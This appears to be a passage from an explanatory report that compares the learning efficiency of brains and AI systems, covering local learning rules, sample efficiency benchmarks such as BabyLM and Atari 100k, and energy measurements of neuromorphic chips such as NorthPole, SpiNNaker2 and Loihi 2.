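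There is much less evidence for analog hardware. Kerjan and colleagues cite very small demonstrations of equilibrium propagation and its relatives on networks of resistors, networks of memristors (devices whose resistance depends on past current) and a quantum machine from the company D-Wave. Their ImageNet result came from a simulation on GPUs, so it shows that the learning rule can scale but not how much energy a physical version would use. Lin and colleagues report that hardware that computes by scattering light has run direct feedback alignment with much better energy efficiency than backpropagation on conventional chips, but this comparison changes both the hardware and the algorithm, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

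Analog circuits also have to exchange data with digital ones. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that the converters, along with calibration and imperfect devices, can cancel the energy saved. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether predictive coding has any computational advantage. GPUs have to simulate the network settling, so the case for predictive coding depends on hardware designed for local rules.

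### The energy of changing a synapse

Chiel and colleagues say that changing synaptic strengths requires significant energy, and that growing and removing connections takes more. Even a local learning rule can therefore use a lot of energy.

Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, found that training a network to store many patterns would take an extremely large amount of energy if every synaptic change were permanent. Much of it would go to changes that are later reversed. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, a later study of the same problem, describes weights as following a random walk during training, in which each step often partly undoes the previous one.

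Suppose a synapse makes 10,000 steps of equal size, each randomly up or down. It will typically end only about 100 steps from where it started. If the energy of a permanent change is proportional to its size, making every step permanent takes about 100 times as much energy as making one permanent change at the end.

Li and van Rossum propose that the brain does something close to this. In mammals, early changes in a synapse's strength fade but take little energy, while lasting changes take much more. Under their proposal, called synaptic caching, a synapse stores each change temporarily and only occasionally makes the total permanent. They report that this uses many times less energy than making every change permanent. The reduction depends on how slowly the temporary changes fade compared with how often new examples arrive. If they fade too fast, the synapse has to make them permanent early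 or lose them.

Synaptic caching works with any learning rule, including backpropagation, so it is a source of efficiency separate from locality. Machine learning already does something similar by adding up the gradients from a batch of examples before changing the weights. This saves less energy on a GPU than in the brain, since overwriting a number takes about the same energy however much the number changes.

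### Whether local learning explains the brain's advantage

On a digital chip, local learning can reduce the number of operations per example by at most a factor of about three, because a training step takes as much work as three forward passes and one forward pass is still needed. The reduction would be smaller in practice, since every rule has to calculate some change for each weight. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes about 100,000 times as many operations as a human lifetime of learning. A threefold reduction would still leave a factor of more than 30,000.

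Reducing data movement could save more. Under a strictly local rule, all the information for updating a synapse is already there, so nothing has to store activations elsewhere or fetch copies of weights. But a GPU keeps most of its weights and activations in separate memory whichever rule it runs, so it gains little, as Mono-Forward's savings of 20% or less show. Backpropagation on a chip with memory beside its arithmetic would still have to send errors between layers and store activations until the errors arrived. Most of the saving therefore depends on having both a local rule and hardware that keeps data in place, so it comes from an interaction between algorithm and hardware.

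For the brain too, local rules may save only a modest amount of energy. If the cortex ran a backward pass that took as many spikes as the forward one, total energy use would rise by a factor of about 1.7, because signalling accounts for about 70% of the energy used in grey matter. This estimate is rough, because a real backward pass might need more precise signals than spikes easily carry, and storing past activity would take extra energy. But it is far below the factor of 500,000 between the energy a brain uses to learn and the energy used to train a frontier model.

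Another view is that locality is an unavoidable handicap for the brain. A synapse has no access to the strength of a synapse several cells away, while an engineer can copy a weight from anywhere on a chip. Wu and colleagues measured how much such a restriction lowers accuracy by dividing a 12-layer image classifier into blocks and letting gradients flow only within each block. With forward-forward goals and one layer per block, the classifier reached 53% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with each increase in block size, reaching 79% with all 12 layers in one block. Backpropagation on the ordinary training goal reached 86%. If the cortex faces a similar restriction, it learns well despite its learning rule, and something else must explain why it needs so few examples.

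Spyra and Dzwinel, however, found that accuracy rose by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, when they stopped gradients from passing between layers and kept nearly everything else the same. They suggest that training layers separately may limit how much each one can memorise, which would help when data are scarce. They tested only small, fully connected networks, and Wu and colleagues found the opposite in deeper ones. Still, a brain has far more synapses than a child has experiences to learn from, so a rule that discourages memorising might suit it better than it suits a language model trained on terabytes of text.

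## Sample efficiency: learning from fewer examples

A child of 12 has heard about 100 million words, while AI companies train large language models on tens of trillions. Sample efficiency is how few examples, or how little experience, a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Training efficiency is how little computation it needs. A learner can have one without the other. Suppose one student reads a textbook four times and another reads four textbooks once each, and both do equally well in the exam. They have done the same amount of reading, but the first student learned from a quarter as many examples.

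### Words heard and words read

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 a day, or 44 million in four years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a total of about 350 million by college age.

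Language models are trained on far more words. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need 730 years to hear the 8 billion tokens in the training text of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, gives 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3, both Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3's text would take about 1.35 million years to hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between children and language models at three or four orders of magnitude. For DeepSeek-V3 the gap is more than five orders of magnitude, since 14.8 trillion is 148,000 times 100 million.

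Children also need fewer examples as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank measured this change using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In the best-fitting model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to a power. A power of 1 would mean that every hour of listening counts equally, and the odds would rise by a fifth between 20 and 24 months. The estimated powers ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, which means the odds rise about 7- to 11-fold over those four months.

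Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their power stayed at about 1. Children's faster learning might come from maturing memory and quicker processing, or from using known words to work out new ones. The data aren't enough to separate these explanations, and the parents' reports also reflect children's growing ability to pronounce words.

### A language model on a child's ration

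BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits language models to roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can use their own text instead. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to about ten passes through the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this limit. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher in 2024, and no child hears every sentence hundreds of times.

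The best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". A model is right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found that the best model in the review scored 86% with 100 million words of training text and 81% with 10 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the pooled answers of 20 people score 96%.

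A model trained on only as much text as a child encounters can come close to an individual person on ordinary grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries even match a Llama model from Meta with 70 billion weights. This suggests that most of a large model's training text does little to improve its grammar.

The gap between children and language models is clearer on harder grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Children almost never make this mistake. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), models preferred questions based on word order after training on 8.5 million words of speech to children, close to the low estimate of what American children hear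 by age three. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2 models did little better than chance at forming questions whatever text they trained on, up to 50 million words. By age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children have grammar much like that of adults.

BabyLM's organisers and reviewers read these results differently. The organisers, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from human-scale data, though not yet in the way people do, which fits the BLiMP results. The reviewers, Bazin and colleagues, conclude that consistently high scores still require more text than a person learns from, which fits the results on question formation.

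### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a comparison without language. The Atari 100k benchmark lets a learner take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play. The human players had the same limit on practice, according to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026). *JEDI* (2026) gives the usual score:

**score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)**

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a person gets 1. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, has one of the strongest results, with a mean of 2.43, a median of 1.29, and better-than-human scores in 15 of the 26 games, according to the LessWrong post. The system in *Mixture-of-World Models* reached 1.10.

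A few games raise the mean a great deal. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 1,183 points in Alien and 75 in Boxing. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores for the two games of 7,128 and 12.1 for people, and 228 and 0.1 for random play. On a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1, the agent scored 0.14 in Alien and 6.2 in Boxing, so its mean is 3.2 even though people play Alien far better. EfficientZero V2 did best in fast games with frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored about 100 points, while people score about 70,000.

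Most of these systems use a world model, a network that learns to predict what the game will do after each action. The agent then practises inside the world model instead of the game. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes this as moving trial and error out of the real environment, where experience is limited, and into computation. The system in *Mixture-of-World Models* trained for about 3.5 hours per game on a machine with Nvidia RTX 4090 cards. If it used one card at its rated 450 watts, each game required 5.7 million joules, about 40 times what a brain uses in two hours.

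Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that counts of training examples should include imagined play. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, learned from 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says all 40 million would still matter for understanding the system even if engineers showed that only 100 had to be real. He adds that people stop paying attention to the world while they replay a game in their heads, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

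### From less data to a better algorithm

People often infer from these gaps that the brain has a better learning algorithm than any machine. That follows only if people need less data, learn the same task as machines, and start from the same point, so that only the learner is left to explain the difference. The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in the podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that it does not.

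People learn from fewer words than language models do, but they may not learn from less data. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain 57 times as much data as a language model's training text contains. The LessWrong post corrects three of his figures. Each fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second rather than 10 bytes, the two eyes see much the same scene, and training texts have grown. With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes through the eyes, 4 times the storage that 40 trillion tokens need and 15 times the information in them. Hearing, touch and the sense of balance might double the child's total.

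But Byrnes points out that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where they need the missing sense. By his rough recollection, vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, so if the quantity of data explained human learning, losing sight should matter enormously. Much of what the eye sends also repeats what it sent a moment before. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Even at 100 billion, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 150 times as much.

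BabyLM also provides little evidence that sensory input helps models learn from fewer examples. Choshen and colleagues say that no entry trained on both pictures and text has beaten the organisers' baseline models. But there have been few such entries, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data held them back.

People also choose much of their experience. A child can ask about something they don't understand, and a student can practise what they got wrong, so each example may teach them more than a random page of text teaches a model. The evidence from machines is mixed. BabyLM entrants who sorted text from easy to hard saw no consistent gain, and models that learned from a teacher model did not beat those in the main track. Using the model's own errors to guide training works better. The winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025 focused training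 on words the model predicted poorly, but it scored only one point above the best baseline.

The tasks also differ. A large language model learns dozens of languages, programming and law, while a 12-year-old has learned perhaps one or two languages and some schoolwork. Some of the 148,000-fold gap therefore reflects breadth rather than inefficiency, but nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what the child knows.

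Driving seems a better comparison because people and machines do the same job. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed three or four orders of magnitude more experience, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years. The LessWrong post responds that a Tesla's network must fit into 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits it to far fewer weights than the brain has synapses. Byrnes thinks the obstacle is the algorithm. He says that if a general-purpose learner could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have built one, because it would be much easier than what the car companies do. The LessWrong post instead gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match a human driver after two years of varied real driving.

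### What people bring to a new task

The weakest assumption is that people and machines start from the same point. In a 2018 experiment that the LessWrong post describes, Dubey and colleagues hid the cues that people rely on in a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks and disguised which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original game in less than 2 minutes but took more than 20 when the main cues were hidden together. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program that had never used the cues, though disguising the similarity between objects slowed it down. People learn an ordinary game quickly largely because they already know that ladders are for climbing and that falling is dangerous.

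Some of this knowledge comes from childhood, and some may come from evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most

**3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits**

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at two bits per base pair. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which counts each base pair as a whole byte. DeepSeek-V3's weights, at 8 bits each, take up about 900 times as much space as the genome. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain's 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses could hold between 80,000 and 800,000 times as much as the genome. Evolution therefore can't have passed on the strengths of individual synapses the way a company copies a trained model.

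This limit still leaves room for a lot of inherited knowledge. If each word carries about 5 bits of information, the 100 million words a child hears carry 5 × 10⁸ bits, less than a tenth of the genome's capacity. The limit would be tighter, about 10⁸ bits, if only the 1 to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins counted, but other parts also guide brain development.

A short set of instructions can also produce a large structure. The Transmitter calls the genome a bottleneck that forces evolution to compress its solutions into rules for growing circuits, which carry out complex tasks by instinct. In a rough parallel from machine learning, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple random rules before it saw any real text. The LessWrong post reports that it then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model trained from scratch.

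Evolution may also have supplied goals. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, thinks the genome encodes reward functions, such as curiosity and the wish for approval, that direct what a child learns. Agent57, a Google DeepMind program that rewarded itself for finding new things, beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set, including some where ordinary programs fail because points are rare. But it needed vastly more than two hours of play, so it shows that such rewards help exploration, not that they make a learner as quick as a person.

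The brain's rules for wiring, its rules for changing synapses and its built-in rewards are all parts of its algorithm or architecture. If they make people learn faster, the brain does have a better algorithm for its environment, and evolution explains how it got one. Describing evolution as pretraining therefore doesn't quite show that the brain's algorithm is nothing special, though it is often meant to. It does weaken the idea that the difference in sample efficiency comes from one general learning rule that is better than backpropagation.

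### Learning after pretraining

A pretrained language model has a similar head start. It can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, without any change to its weights. The LessWrong post compares this to a child who hears "zebra" once and attaches the word to a category learned years before. It concludes that deep learning looks inefficient mostly because researchers measure it starting from random weights.

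The head start took far more text than a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the circuits behind this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times what a child has heard by age 12. Frank's results also support this, because what children already know helps them learn later words faster, while the small language models gained no such advantage.

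Patel's best argument concerns skills that companies add after pretraining. They pay hundreds of human experts in each field to write examples and grading criteria, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student practises a textbook problem once or twice. A person with a general education doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, so the lack of a head start can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples. The LessWrong post replies that companies have had little reason to use less text, since it is plentiful and extra passes over it use as much computing as fresh text. This weakens the comparison, because nobody has tried as hard to make large models learn from few examples as to make them learn with less computing. But Patel's figures come from tasks that require expensive experts, which gives companies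 a reason to use fewer examples.

Some also attribute the brain's ability to learn from little data to its large number of connections, but Patel calculates that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

### Fewer examples, more computation on each

Learning from fewer examples saves no energy if each example takes proportionally more operations. According to the LessWrong post, training a model on the same text up to four times lowers its error on new text almost as much as training it once on an equal total amount of fresh text. A model trained four times on the same text is nearly four times as sample efficient, but it does as many operations and uses as much energy as it would with four times as much text.

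Another method uses a model to write variations on existing documents. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given, but writing the variations required extra computation. Lee and colleagues' artificial patterns, however, saved both real text and computation.

Rough totals for a child and two language models show how large the trade can be. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per token for every weight in use, since each weight needs three multiply-accumulates of two FLOPs each. The table's total for the child counts everything the brain does in 12 years, at the 10¹⁵ FLOP a second implied by Davidson and colleagues' estimate for a lifetime of learning.

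| Learner | Words or tokens | FLOP per word or token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM model with 120 million weights, ten passes | 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Child up to age 12 | 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |

DeepSeek-V3 is trained on 148,000 times as many words as the child hears, but the child does about 17,000 times as much computation per word. DeepSeek-V3's total computation is therefore only about nine times the child's. Most of the child's computation goes to seeing, moving and other things besides language. But even if only 1% went to language, the child would do about 170 times as much per word as DeepSeek-V3.

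These figures depend on treating a synaptic event as one FLOP. If it equals 100, the child does more total computation than DeepSeek-V3 did in training. Companies have since trained models with far more computation, which widens the gap again.

BabyLM's results need the same caution. Choshen and colleagues chose not to limit computation, partly because entries probably use less than a child does. According to the table, a child uses about 500,000 times as much. A BabyLM model that falls short of a five-year-old has therefore had about as many words as the child but almost none of the computation. More computation alone is not enough, since Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between an entry's FLOPs and its score in the main tracks in 2025. The extra computation may have to go into a different procedure. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explores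 passing each input through the same layers several times.

Sample efficiency is a property of the algorithm, but whether it is practical depends on the hardware. A learner that makes the most of each example needs many operations, so it benefits from low-energy operations and plenty of memory. Concentrating barely raises the brain's power use, so a person can work harder on each word with little extra energy. A data centre's energy use rises roughly in proportion to the computing it does, so as long as new text costs almost nothing, its owners save money by training on more text instead of doing more computation on each word.

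## Neuromorphic processors as a test of transfer to silicon

Brains combine low-energy operations with memory close to computation, and engineers have tried to give silicon both by building neuromorphic processors, chips that copy features of nervous systems. These chips also help show which of the brain's energy savings depend on its hardware. If a feature of the brain saves energy when engineers build it from transistors, the saving doesn't require living tissue, so it comes from architecture or algorithm rather than the substrate.

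Engineers have copied five features of the brain in neuromorphic processors. Spikes, low precision and memory placed beside computation appear in the comparisons above. The other two are event-driven operation, in which a circuit works only when a signal reaches it, and on-chip learning, in which a chip changes its own weights as it runs.

A clean test would compare two chips made with the same process, one with the neuromorphic feature and one without, doing the same task equally well. Published comparisons rarely do this. Most compare a research chip with a GPU, so the manufacturing process, software, precision and sometimes the network also differ.

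### How the spiking chips work

*From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes the shared design of digital neuromorphic processors as many tiny cores joined by a network on the chip. Each core's own memory holds the weights of the connections that reach its neurons and a running total for each neuron. When a spike arrives, the core looks up the weights for the neuron that sent it and adds them to the totals, and any neuron whose total passes its threshold fires. If no spikes arrive, the core has nothing to compute. One core can simulate many neurons by taking them in turn, because transistors work much faster than living cells.

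One-bit spikes lose much of their efficiency on silicon. Each living neuron has its own output fibre, which identifies the sender. Neurons on a chip have to share wires, so each spike travels as a packet of data containing the sender's number, which takes 20 bits on a chip with a million neurons. Adding an 8-bit value to the packet would make it only 40% longer and let it carry 256 different messages instead of one.

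The loss may matter little if each spike sets off many additions. In SENECA, a neuromorphic chip that Yousefzadeh helped to develop, processing the spikes took far more energy than transporting them. But a chip also has to store where each spike should go. NeuronFlow, a commercial design, stores this information in routing tables that take up about a quarter of its memory.

TrueNorth, which IBM introduced in 2014, follows the template strictly. It has about a million neurons, and each can send its spikes to only one core, out of up to 64 million in a large system. This restriction also helps keep its energy per synaptic event low.

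Intel's Loihi 2, released in 2021, is more flexible. Engineers can program its neurons, its spikes can carry whole numbers, and its cores can change their own weights. SpiNNaker2 goes further and simulates neurons in software. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), each chip has 152 small ARM processors in groups of four, and the full machine will have 10 million processors in ten server racks. SpiNNaker2 also has special circuits for common operations such as multiply-accumulates.

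SpiNNaker2 can simulate ten times as much neural activity per watt as the first SpiNNaker, but it also has much smaller transistors, made with a 22-nanometre process instead of a 130-nanometre one. Under Mead's 1990 rule of thumb, energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to transistor area. The smaller transistors alone could therefore have given a 35-fold gain, so we can infer little about the design from the tenfold improvement.

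### NorthPole keeps the memory and drops the spikes

NorthPole, IBM's successor to TrueNorth, comes closest to an experiment on the five features because it keeps some and abandons others. Each of its 256 cores multiplies whole blocks of integers using ordinary dense arithmetic. A core does 2,048 operations per clock cycle on 8-bit numbers, 4,096 on 4-bit numbers and 8,192 on 2-bit numbers. Each core also has 0.75 megabytes of its own memory, or 192 megabytes in all, and another 32 megabytes hold data on its way in or out. Once loaded, the weights stay on the chip.

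| Feature | TrueNorth | Loihi 2 | SpiNNaker2 | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Yes | Yes, and they can carry numbers | Yes, in software | No |
| Event-driven operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory beside computation | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus external memory | Yes |
| Low precision | Yes | 8-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 8, 4 or 2 bits |
| On-chip learning | No | Yes | Yes, in software | No |

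IBM's first NorthPole paper, *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (2023), reports that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process. Both ran ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Because the transistors were similar, most of the difference must come from how the two chips arrange and use them. However, the GPU was an old design by 2023, and IBM measured its own chip.

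NorthPole's advantage was larger on a language model. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues) describes running a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. Together the cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or about 42 tokens per joule. An Nvidia H100 produced 0.58 tokens per joule, so NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient in this test.

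That figure comes from an H100 serving one user, while NorthPole was serving 28. Batching makes a GPU more efficient but makes each user wait longer. The table shows how much NorthPole's advantage depends on batch size.

| Chip | Process | Requests at once | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's advantage | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (16 cards) | 12 nm | 28 | 42.2 | | 1.0 |
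| H100 | 4 nm | 1 | 0.58 | 72.7 times | 2.5 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 16 | 4.8 | 8.8 times | 4.8 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 64 | 8.0 | 5.3 times | 20 |
| L4 | 5 nm | 1 | 1.5 | 28 times | 9.3 |
| L4 | 5 nm | 64 | 19.2 | 2.2 times | 46 |

NorthPole is 2.2 times as efficient as the most efficient GPU setting and answers each user 47 times faster. The larger ratios are relevant for a service that needs quick replies, while 2.2 is the fairer number for processing documents overnight.

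The power figures also favour NorthPole. Appuswamy and colleagues had no instruments to measure how GPU power changed with the number of requests, so they used a fixed value for each GPU. For the H100 they used its rated maximum of 700 watts. A GPU serving one request probably draws much less, and at half that power the 72.7-fold advantage would fall to about 36-fold. The GPUs also had to use 16-bit activations because no suitable 4-bit software existed, although IBM attributes the result mainly to on-chip memory and secondarily to precision.

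NorthPole outperformed the GPUs even though the GPUs had much more advanced transistors. The 4-bit model lost little accuracy, scoring 0.292 on a set of programming problems, compared with 0.300 for the 16-bit original.

Each token needs about one operation per weight, and the test had equal numbers of prompt and output tokens, so the measurements imply that NorthPole used about 4 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation. That is 20 to 200 times the energy of a synaptic event. The chip's arithmetic uses far less energy per operation at full speed, but a real language model keeps it busy only part of the time.

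### A whole system instead of a card

The figure of 42 watts per card excludes the servers that hold the cards. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) measured complete servers in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*. They ran an 8-billion-weight model on 84 cards in six servers, which together drew 10 kilowatts, or 119 watts per card, although a card itself draws less than 55. Each server drew 615 watts when idle.

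With 28 users, this system wrote 9,552 tokens a second, so each token took about 1 joule. The smaller model had used 0.024 joules per token on the cards alone, 44 times less. The ratio is the product of three changes:

**5.25 times as many cards × 2.8 times the power per card × a third of the output ≈ 44**

The larger model fills more cards because it has 40 layers instead of 14 and uses 8-bit activations instead of 4-bit ones. The power per card is higher because it includes the servers. The drop in output seems to come from idle cards. Each request passes through about 80 groups of cards in sequence, and each group handles one request at a time, so 28 users can occupy only about a third of the groups. When DeBole and colleagues halved the number of users, the output halved while the delay per token stayed at 2.8 milliseconds, as expected if most cards were idle.

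NorthPole cards can't simply take on more users, because each conversation needs on-chip memory for the stored results of its earlier words. Keeping memory beside computation limits how much memory fits. An H100 has about 400 times as much memory outside its processor as NorthPole has in its cores. A 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI would need 440 NorthPole cards in 28 servers.

The paper gives no GPU baseline, so it can't confirm the earlier ratios. Its evidence on accuracy is stronger, since the 8-billion-weight model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, against 56.4 for the original. Reaching that accuracy took two weeks of further training on eight H100s. NorthPole runs the model efficiently but still depends on GPUs for training, which it cannot do itself.

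### Spiking chips on control tasks

The chips that kept spikes have mostly shown savings on much smaller problems. In *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform*, Arfa, Vogginger and Mayr (2025) trained spiking networks on two standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and swinging a two-jointed arm above a line (Acrobot). They ran the networks on SpiNNaker2 and on an Nvidia GTX 1650, a budget gaming GPU from 2019.

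SpiNNaker2 used 24 times less energy than the GPU on CartPole (6 millijoules versus 145) and 32 times less on Acrobot (10 millijoules versus 321). It scored the same as the GPU on one task and slightly better on the other, even with 8-bit weights.

The networks were tiny, however. The CartPole network has about 4,700 weights and runs for ten time steps per decision, so a full game of 200 decisions needs at most 9.5 million additions, which would take about a microjoule at 10⁻¹³ joules each. SpiNNaker2 used about 6,000 times that much energy, and the GPU used 150,000 times as much, so almost all the energy on both chips went to something other than arithmetic. The true ratios may be larger, because the measured run lasted only 0.02 seconds. Arfa and colleagues describe the figures as covering one game, but a game of 200 decisions at 10 milliseconds each lasts two seconds.

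The GPU drew about 7 watts out of a rated 75, so it was close to idle. A GPU is a weak baseline for a network this small, and a cheap microcontroller running an ordinary network might be much harder to beat. The test shows that SpiNNaker2 runs small spiking networks with less overhead than a GPU, but not whether spikes were a good way to solve the task. The comparison covers only inference, and in Nourse and Quinn's short SpiNNaker2 runs, loading and reading out the network took most of the energy.

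On-chip learning has been tested even less. *All On-Board* (2026) ran both the learner and a simulation of CartPole on Loihi 2, so no data left the chip during training. Loihi 2 drew 600 times less power than a conventional processor that trained equally well, and made each weight update 2.8 times faster, so it used more than 1,000 times less energy per update.

*All On-Board* does not present a fair GPU comparison, which would have needed the same simulation and the same integer arithmetic on the GPU. An Nvidia V100S running off-the-shelf software used about 1,000 times more energy than the neuromorphic chip and took ten times longer, but most of that software was built for networks thousands of times larger. The result supports the idea that learning can run on the chip at very low power. However, the learner, the simulation, the precision and the chip all differ from the baseline, so it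 is unknown how much of the energy difference comes from on-chip learning.

### Spiking chips on language models

Language models provide a more demanding test, because GPUs run them well. *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023) describes a recurrent network whose units pass on a value only when it crosses a threshold. SpiNNaker2 ran it on a fraction of a watt and used less energy than an Nvidia GPU when each processed one sequence at a time. The GPU tended to be more efficient at larger batches, because it could process more sequences in the same time, while SpiNNaker2's running time grew in proportion to their number. The NorthPole table shows the same pattern for a much larger model.

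*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 370 million weights. It avoids the large matrix multiplications of transformers, the usual kind of language model, and suits Loihi 2's low-precision, event-driven cores. The paper reports preliminary results of up to three times the speed and half the energy of transformers on a low-power GPU.

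A factor of two is small compared with the savings on CartPole, and part of it comes from the network rather than the chip. Abreu and colleagues compared their network on Loihi 2 with a different kind of network on the GPU. Running their own network on both chips would have separated the two effects. They did show, on a GPU, that cutting their network's precision didn't reduce its accuracy, but that test didn't compare it with the transformers.

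The savings shrink as the networks grow and the baselines improve, from a factor of 1,000 on a game with four input numbers to a factor of two on a small language model. These results come from a handful of studies with different chips, so they may exaggerate the decline. But the trend fits the hardware survey by Xu and colleagues, who find neuromorphic savings most reliable in always-on sensing and other tasks whose data are naturally sparse in time. As spikes become more frequent, the energy for sending them rises and the advantage shrinks.

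### What the energy figures include

Including or excluding idle power can change a result severalfold. *Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2020) compared a SpiNNaker2 prototype with the first Loihi on recognising a spoken keyword. Loihi's published figure was 270 microjoules per decision, or 37 without 70 milliwatts of overhead, which probably came from the conventional processors on the chip. The prototype used 7.1 microjoules after its own idle energy was subtracted, so Loihi used 38 times as much with the overhead and 5 times as much without it. Yousefzadeh lists 372 microjoules for Loihi on what appears to be the same task, and the difference from 37 looks too large for method alone to explain.

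Subtracting idle energy from both chips favours the slower one, because a chip that runs longer also draws idle power for longer, and the subtraction leaves that energy out. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) provides an example. The algorithm describes an image with as few features as possible, and its neurons suppress one another until only a few stay active, which suits an event-driven chip. Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy (energy above the idle level) than a GPU, but the GPU finished much sooner.

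*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares simulations of roundworm neurons on Loihi 2 and on a low-power Nvidia module. It counts all of Loihi 2's power but only the Nvidia module's power above idle, so any power saving it finds from using Loihi 2 is a lower bound. Few other comparisons are biased against the neuromorphic chip in this way.

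Common rules would help, and *NeuroBench* (2023), a benchmark from a large group of neuromorphic researchers, is an attempt to provide them. For complete systems, entrants must describe their hardware, how they load and prepare data, and which components their power measurement covers. Auditors may ask for corrections. But the systems differ too much for a single measurement method, so entrants choose their own, and two entries may not be comparable.

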